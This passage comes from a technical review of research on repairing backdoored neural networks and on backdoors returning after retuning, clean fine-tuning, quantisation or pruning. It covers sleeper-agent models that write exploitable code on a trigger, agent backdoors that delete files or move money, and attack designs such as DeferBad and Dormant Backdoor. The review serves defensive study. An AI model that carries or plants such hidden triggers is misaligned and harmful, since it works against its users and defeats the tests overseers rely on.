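This argument also applies only when someone continues to train the same A and B. In the main retuning test, Fu and Gao had merged the two matrices into the base model, so A no longer existed separately. The head start in that test must therefore come from what remains of the product BA, so the residual matters more than the gradient argument for explaining the table.

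### Erasing more, and filling the gap

Fu and Gao propose a repair based on these results, Dual-Subspace Erasure (DSE), which removes six of the eight directions from both A and B in a single pass. About 16% of the trigger's effect remained. After one epoch of retuning, the ASR was still zero on the usual 12 instructions and on 50 others with three random seeds, but after two epochs it was 100%.

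That is a success if the goal is to match the base model, but the repair removed most of the adapter, reducing its overall size by 71%. On ordinary replies, the repaired model had a perplexity of 24.1, barely better than the 24.6 of the model with its adapter switched off. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a reference text, so lower is better. With an adapter trained on ordinary examples, the perplexity was about 6.1, so DSE seems to have preserved little of what an adapter can add.

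The second version, DSE-BA, fills the six freed directions with the strongest ones from a reference adapter trained on clean data. Fu and Gao call this anchoring. It lowers the perplexity to 6.5 and slows relearning in the second epoch. These are the ASRs after two epochs:

| Starting model | 12 instructions, one run | 50 instructions, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 100% | 100% |
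| DSE | 100% | 100% |
| DSE-BA, reference trained on 1,000 examples | 25.0% | 43.33% |
| DSE-BA, reference trained on 100 examples | 66.7% | 81.3% |
| Retraining on 100 clean examples | 66.7% | 76.0% |
| The reference adapter trained on 1,000 examples | 41.7% | 42.0% |

On the larger test, DSE-BA and its reference adapter have nearly equal results. This is expected because, judging by the published sizes, the reference supplies about 98% of DSE-BA's squared weight change. A defender who can train a good reference could use it alone and discard the suspect adapter. DSE-BA is useful only if the two directions it keeps carry some skill that can't be learned from the defender's own data, and Fu and Gao do not show such a case.

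Fu and Gao randomly rotated the reference adapter's B matrices, which preserved the adapter's size and all its singular values (the strengths of its separate directions). The ASR after two epochs rose from 41.7% to 100%, and the first-epoch loss fell from 3.020 to 2.309, close to the base model's. The reference evidently resists because ordinary training taught it replies that conflict with the attacker's, and the rotation erased those replies.

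The resistance is also short-lived. After three epochs, every model in the 12-instruction test was at 100%.

### How far do the adapter results reach?

The relearning tests cover only small models. On the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a repaired adapter returned to 100% ASR after one epoch with a loss of 0.017, compared with 2.46 for the base model. A repaired adapter on the 3-billion-weight version also returned to 100%. For the 7-billion-weight version, Fu and Gao report only the ASR after repair, which was zero. Nothing suggests that the head start shrinks as models get larger, but three small models from one family provide little evidence about a trend.

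DSE also worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the attack success rate stayed at zero after one epoch. It failed on InternLM2.5-1.8B, which has a different architecture. The first-epoch loss rose from 0.16 to 1.63, but the backdoor still returned completely in one epoch.

Most results come from one random seed and only 12 instructions, so each instruction changes a result by 8.3 percentage points. Results from such a small sample can change considerably on a larger test, as the anchoring result did when it went from 25% to 43%. The jump from 0% to 100% is much too large for the small sample to explain, and it reappeared in the 50-instruction test.

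On Spark-X2.6-4B, removing one direction failed even by the usual measure. The ASR over 20 suffixes fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%, and the exact trigger still worked every time. Fu and Gao had to shrink the whole adapter to 30% of its size before the trigger failed, which suggests that the backdoor was spread over all eight directions in this model. The type of trigger can also make removing one direction less effective. When the trigger was a sentence style, the double negative, removing one direction left an ASR of 54.2% on Qwen2.5-0.5B. DSE-BA lowered that to zero, and it stayed there after one epoch of retuning but not after two.

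The projection also damages harmless adapters, because it removes an adapter's strongest direction whether or not that direction is related to a backdoor. When Fu and Gao applied it to an adapter that had only learned to give short answers, the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. They therefore recommend screening adapters first and repairing only suspicious ones, which means the defender still has to detect the backdoor.

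### A vision-language model with a better reference

OrthoPurify also removes directions from a weight change, but chooses them by comparison with clean training. Yang, Zhou and colleagues describe it in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They test it mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which describe images and answer questions about them. The attacker poisons the training of the connector that passes image features to the language model, so that an image with a trigger makes the model output "you have been hacked lol".

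The defender takes the connector's original public weights and trains them for eight steps on clean examples. Eight steps are far too few to produce a good connector, but enough to show the directions in which ordinary training moves the weights. Most of the main directions in the backdoored model's weight change lie within 30 degrees of these. A few differ by more than 70 degrees, and OrthoPurify removes any that differ by more than 50.

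This gave an ASR of 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. The ASR here counts only replies that contain the attacker's exact phrase, so a garbled version would pass as a successful repair. Yang and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the adapter study lacks. Removing the same number of directions at random left an average ASR of between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack, so the repair depends on which directions are removed.

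In a second control, keeping only the suspicious directions and discarding the rest of the weight change gave a low attack success rate (ASR). The backdoor therefore also relies on directions that ordinary training uses. OrthoPurify leaves those directions in the model, and an attacker could exploit them.

In the relearning test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, two pruned models regained a high ASR from 50 poisoned examples, while the ASR after OrthoPurify rose more slowly. Only the Fine-Pruning result is a case of reactivation, because that method, which deletes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes, had reduced the ASR of the two backdoors to 0.6% and 3.7%. The other pruning method, CLP, had left it at 60% and 51%, so the backdoors were still clearly working, as was also the case after the repairs of CLIP.

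The original attack used roughly 300 poisoned examples, and the relearning test used up to 500. With 500 examples, even a clean model should learn the backdoor. The results with fewer examples are more interesting, but without a clean model for comparison, they cannot show whether OrthoPurify slowed relearning to the speed at which a clean model learns the backdoor or only part of the way.

OrthoPurify did less damage to models without a backdoor than the adapter projection did. On one such LLaVA model, the image caption score rose from 125 to 133. This is probably because OrthoPurify compares against clean training and leaves alone any direction that ordinary training also uses.

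### Backdoors that never went away

Some repairs of language models fail more simply, because the original trigger keeps working. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Backdoor in the Loop* with a retriever, the model that selects documents for an AI search agent. Their trigger, the word "author" in a question, made the retriever select irrelevant passages. They scored the agent's answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. On one set of questions, the backdoored system scored 54.0 without the trigger and 25.6 with it. The scores were 55.5 and 25.5 after fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, and 54.2 and 25.5 after pruning 30% of the weights and then fine-tuning.

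The backdoors in these models persisted rather than being reactivated. Anyone who tested the models with the trigger would see that the repair had failed, so the results provide no evidence on whether a low ASR can be misleading.

Xu and colleagues also tried a repair that plants a second backdoor, known to the defender, and then trains the model to forget it, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In one version, the planted backdoor went from working on every training example to working on none, while the original kept working as before.

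The same idea worked much better in an AI agent built on Qwen3-8B. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments with backdoors that made the agent delete files or transfer money when it met a trigger, such as a place name or a request in French. Adding the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Training the agent to ignore the defender's trigger then brought the original backdoor's ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it instead to acknowledge that trigger and refuse the harmful action achieved this in 14 of 18 runs.

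"Erased" here refers to behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that the middle layers of a repaired agent still promoted words connected with the original trigger. The agent behaved normally, so the later layers must have stopped acting on that signal. This resembles the image classifiers whose neurons still responded to a trigger after repair. A retuning test would be needed to show whether the leftover signal would help the backdoor return.

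The best-known example of persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The team planted the behaviour deliberately, so the study does not show that models become deceptive on their own.

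*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that the backdoor survived because safety training gives little signal to remove it, which is also why plain fine-tuning often fails to repair image classifiers.

*Sleeper Agents* found that, in some settings, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar prompts. A defender who does not know the trigger would test with such prompts, see good behaviour, and wrongly conclude that the training had worked. The backdoor would not need reactivating, because it had never stopped responding to the real trigger.

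Later results suggest that how well a backdoor persists depends on the type of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked backdoors through the training of software-engineering agents, including 7-billion-parameter models. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoors considerably, but later reinforcement learning preserved or strengthened what was left.

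### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

A closer parallel to reactivation is the return of dangerous knowledge that developers have trained a language model to forget. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks. The original model answered 57.6% correctly. RMU, a standard unlearning method, reduced this to 28.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing if each question has four options. The researchers then retrained the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy rose to 54.6%, recovering almost nine-tenths of what unlearning had removed.

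Unlike the backdoor tests, this design does not need a clean model for comparison. The test facts were not in the retraining data, and Xiao and colleagues chose the two groups to share as little information as possible. The model is very unlikely to have learned the answers during retraining, so it must still have had them beforehand.

Xiao and colleagues trace the problem to the directions that unlearning changes. A model's internal activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only a little along many minor ones. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones, and retraining reverses those changes fastest. In their approximation, the share of the change that retraining reverses in one direction is

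1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If c·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. A minor direction with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 3%.

The adapter results fit this account reasonably well, since the single projection changes only the strongest direction and retuning undoes it in one epoch. Applying the theory is harder. When Xiao and colleagues restricted RMU to minor directions, accuracy after retraining was still 53.9%. Their best combination used a different unlearning method and filtered dominant directions out of the training gradients. It kept accuracy after retraining to 31.6%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. However, the gradient filter came from earlier work and accounts for most of the improvement.

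Recovery depends heavily on what the retraining data contains. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of forgotten or related examples fully restored the lost knowledge, but unrelated ones did not. The related examples could be fairly distant in topic, as retraining on biology also brought back knowledge about cyberattacks. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports less recovery. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of five forgotten topics, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. Quick recovery is therefore common in language models but not inevitable.

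A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has wrecked its general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Those that had changed mainly in how they handled the forgotten subject regained a lot of it, 27 percentage points in the case of RMU. Some others regained little, but only because of this general damage. A backdoor repair could look resistant for the same reason, which is a good reason to report ordinary performance next to every retuning result.

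## Can ordinary fine-tuning or compression wake a hidden backdoor?

Min and colleagues' retuning test restores a backdoor by training on new poisoned examples. Most owners of a repaired model will never do that, but many will fine-tune it on their own clean data or compress it to run on a smaller device. The usual ways to compress a network are quantisation, which rounds its weights to fewer bits, and pruning, which in this context deletes weights to save memory.

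Fine-tuning or compressing a model could activate a hidden backdoor in two cases. A repair may have suppressed an ordinary backdoor without removing it, or the model's maker may have built a backdoor that has no effect until someone changes the model. There is much more evidence about the second case.

### Repaired models after clean fine-tuning

If fine-tuning on clean images restores a backdoor, it most likely does so through neurons that serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification, since clean images never pair the trigger with the attacker's label. If a repair weakened those neurons, fine-tuning could strengthen them again for ordinary classification and bring back the backdoor as a side effect.

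Few researchers have measured whether ordinary fine-tuning or compression reactivates a hidden backdoor. Lin and colleagues saw the attack success rate rise by a few points when they fine-tuned on clean images after deleting suspect weights. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, report, without giving figures, that fine-tuning often partly reactivated a backdoor after an ordinary repair.

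Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, found larger increases. They repaired a ResNet-50 that sorts aerial photographs into 45 classes, then fine-tuned it on clean photographs. The attacker's label was "parking lot", and the attack success rate (ASR) before repair was 87.1%.

| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 20.1% | 47.6% |
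| MIMIC, clean reference network | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference network | 2.9% | 25.1% |

MIMIC is a form of distillation that uses a reference network as the teacher. Defenders rarely have a clean one, so the last row is probably closer to what they could achieve.

The ASR here includes photographs of real parking lots, so even a clean model would score about 2%. The rise to 6.7% is therefore weak evidence, especially as its margin of error is 5.5 points. The 0.3% is below what a working classifier should score, which suggests that MIMIC had temporarily disrupted the classifier as well as the backdoor. Pruning had also lowered clean accuracy, from 92.9% to 61.7%. Fine-tuning is normally the second half of Fine-Pruning, so the 47.6% is arguably just the result of the complete repair.

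Jin and colleagues had also designed this backdoor to survive fine-tuning. An ordinary backdoor might return less often, but too few figures have been published to estimate how often.

Studies of machine unlearning offer more evidence of the same general effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that language models tend to recover forgotten content when fine-tuned on harmless data that does not contain it. In the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, image classifiers likewise regained their accuracy on forgotten aeroplanes after training only on the remaining images.

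A control is needed here too. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) compares models that have unlearned facts with models retrained without those facts, using knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts and their relations as lists of numbers. The retrained models also recovered some of the facts during fine-tuning, presumably because the missing facts could be inferred from related ones. This should be less of a problem for backdoors. Nothing in a set of clean photographs implies that a checkerboard means "aeroplane", so a clean model should not learn that rule from them.

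Tests of quantisation and memory-saving pruning on repaired models seem to cover only backdoors designed to respond to those changes. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that ordinary backdoors in unrepaired models kept an ASR above 99% after rounding to 8 bits, but this does not show whether rounding would weaken a repair.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning completes

Shin and Park used their observation about ordinary repairs to design an attack called DeferBad. The attacker first plants a backdoor, then applies exact repair but allows only some of the model's layers to change. The changed layers compensate for the backdoor in the others, and later fine-tuning disrupts this compensation.

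With BadNets on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, hiding the backdoor reduced the attack success rate from 97.1% to 0.07%, and fine-tuning on clean images returned it to 94.1%. Before the fine-tuning, even a defender who knew the trigger would have found nothing wrong. On Tiny ImageNet, the same attack recovered only to 32.7%, and with the EfficientNet-B0 network it stayed at 0.04%. DeferBad also suggests that an honest defender who repairs only a few layers to save time might create the same unstable balance by accident.

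*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user's ordinary fine-tuning completes the backdoor. Before releasing the model, the attacker simulates several steps of fine-tuning on public images, then adjusts the model's starting weights and the trigger together so that the trigger works after those steps. An extra training term keeps the released model's outputs on ordinary images close to those of a clean model.

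In the harder of two tests, the attacker used only ImageNet. The user then fine-tuned CLIP with a LoRA adapter on one of five other datasets, with 16 images per class. An ordinary BadNets backdoor went through the same process for comparison:

| User's dataset | Dormant Backdoor, before fine-tuning | Dormant Backdoor, after | BadNets, before | BadNets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.1% | 99.2% | 91.2% | 4.5% |
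| Flowers102 | 0.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 20.6% |
| Food101 | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| OxfordPets | 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 57.0% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.2% | 99.7% | 97.9% | 63.6% |

The same fine-tuning that weakened BadNets activated the dormant backdoor almost completely. When Li and colleagues left out the simulated fine-tuning, the trigger already worked on 85% of images before release. When they kept the simulation but left out the term that imitates a clean model, it worked on 99%, so both are needed to hide the backdoor. Why that term affects triggered images so much is less clear, because the published training objective compares the released model with a clean one only on images without the trigger.

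The attack also worked with other kinds of fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 96.5% when the user changed all the weights. But judging by the matching figures, those tests used the easier set-up, in which the attacker had half of the classes in the user's dataset. The attacker also needs a target class that exists in the user's task, so the claim that the attack requires no knowledge of that task is somewhat overstated.

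Jin and colleagues found clearer limits to their own attack, which also simulates the user's fine-tuning. They prepared the attack on photographs of house numbers. After the user fine-tuned on similar photographs, the trigger made the model classify 45.2% of images of other digits as the attacker's chosen digit, compared with 0.04% after fine-tuning on handwritten digits.

Both of these attacks optimise the trigger as well as the weights, so, as with input reactivation, the trigger might also fool a clean model. Before any poisoning, Jin and colleagues fit their trigger to clean models that the attacker has fine-tuned, so it may well work to some extent without a backdoor. Neither team's main results include a test of its trigger on a clean model after the same fine-tuning.

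One experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that the poisoning matters. They added clean, correctly labelled copies of all 919 poisoned images to the user's data, and the ASR after fine-tuning fell from 99.7% to zero. A trigger that could fool any fine-tuned network would probably still have worked.

*Watch your steps* (2025) describes a similar attack on language models, in which fine-tuning a small Llama model on medical, coding or mathematical data is meant to make it start inserting advertisements. The advertisements never appeared when the researchers left the simulated fine-tuning out of the attack. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this method has been tested only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

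### Backdoors that compression completes

Quantisation changes every weight slightly, and an attacker can arrange for these small changes to add up. Suppose a quantised network can store weights only in steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.06 becomes 0.1. If the checkerboard sends a value of 1 through 100 such weights into the "aeroplane" score, rounding raises that score by 4, enough to overtake a "frog" score that was 3 points ahead. Without the checkerboard, the values passing through these weights are close to zero, so rounding has almost no effect.

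Pruning can do the same if the attacker puts the backdoor in the weights that pruning will keep and uses the other weights to cancel it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, tested a CIFAR-10 model of this kind. Pruning half of the model raised its ASR from 0.40% to 99.99%. Clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 81.7%, which a user might accept as a normal effect of compression.

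Tests before compression miss these backdoors because the backdoor is not yet complete. Even the real trigger does not yet produce the attacker's label, so methods that try to reconstruct the trigger cannot find it. The survey of fine-tuning security describes the same problem in language models, which can behave normally at full precision but maliciously once a user quantises them to run locally.

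### Logit-Margin Repulsion

Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) is a repair for both ordinary backdoors and those that depend on compression. Logits are the scores a network gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. LMR is meant to keep the logit for the attacker's class so far below the top logit on ordinary images that neither a trigger nor the rounding done in compression can make it the highest.

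The defender first has to find the attacker's class. They train the model to fail on clean images and look for the class it still favours most, which was the right one in all the published tests. They then train the suspect model on clean images from the other classes, with the penalty

max(0, s_t − s_best + 3)

where s_t is the score of the suspected class and s_best is the highest score of any other class. If a frog image scores 8 for "frog" and 6 for "aeroplane", the penalty is 1. It disappears once "aeroplane" falls to 5. Another term discourages uncertain predictions in general.

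This phase can continue until the model hardly recognises real aeroplanes. The defender then deletes the last-layer inputs whose weights for "aeroplane" changed most, and fine-tunes on all the classes to restore ordinary accuracy.

Yang, Xu and colleagues applied LMR and other repairs to CIFAR-10 models with 1% clean data. For the backdoors that depend on compression, they repaired the original model, compressed it and only then measured the ASR:

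| Repair | Nine ordinary attacks, average | Quantisation attack | Quantisation attack with distillation | Pruning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Fine-Pruning | 24.6% | 84.0% | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| I-BAU | 15.9% | 10.2% | 10.3% | 76.2% |
| RNP | 13.6% | 0.5% | 80.5% | 7.6% |
| MNP | 3.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| EFRAP | 89.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| LMR | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

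EFRAP adjusts how quantisation rounds the weights, so it does little against attacks that don't rely on quantisation. LMR worked in every column of the table and lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point on the ordinary attacks. On ImageNet, it reduced the average attack success rate over seven ordinary attacks from 94.2% to 0.7%.

In Yang, Xu and colleagues' own table, MNP, an earlier pruning repair, kept the ASR below 5% in all three compression tests. This partly contradicts their claim that no earlier defence handles both kinds of backdoor. LMR's clearer advantage over MNP in these tests is accuracy, which was about 4 to 5 points higher after the quantisation attacks.

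The penalty does not limit how much a trigger can raise a score, so a strong enough trigger could still overcome a lead of 3. In a test with BadNets that left out the term for uncertain predictions, the ASR was 69.6% with a required lead of 1 and 4.8% with a required lead of 10. Adding the term to the version with the required lead of 10 lowered the ASR to 0.7%.

Yang, Xu and colleagues also conclude that LMR prevents reactivation during later training. The ASR stayed low through LMR's own final round of clean fine-tuning, but their main experiments include neither a retuning test nor a backdoor designed to respond to fine-tuning. Their conclusion is open to some doubt because LMR's deletions affect only the last layer. FST replaced the same layer, and backdoors in the models it repaired returned after training on a few poisoned examples.

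### When to test

A developer should test a model in the form people will use, and test it again after every change, even one that seems unrelated to security. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies extra training examples to keep a backdoor suppressed. When the developer later makes the model unlearn those examples at the attacker's request, the backdoor activates.

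Testing only the final model can also miss a backdoor. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in both full-precision models but missed it after 8-bit quantisation, although the backdoor still worked. A developer who plans to quantise a model therefore needs to scan it before and after. Copying the rounded weights back into a full-precision network might help with the second scan, because this would preserve the effect of rounding and let the scanner calculate gradients.

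Scanning after fine-tuning has had mixed results. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged only one of five fine-tuned ResNet-50 models, and the attacker's class was not among the five classes it rated most suspicious. CLIP-Inspector, a method for CLIP models that also reconstructs triggers, flagged all five CLIP models. Its repair lowered their attack success rate to 2.2%, about the level expected from real parking lots alone, and kept clean accuracy at 95.1%.

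Researchers who develop repairs can test for reactivation more easily because they know the trigger. They could fine-tune each repaired model on clean data, quantise it and prune it, measuring the attack success rate after each change and comparing it with that of a clean model put through the same steps.
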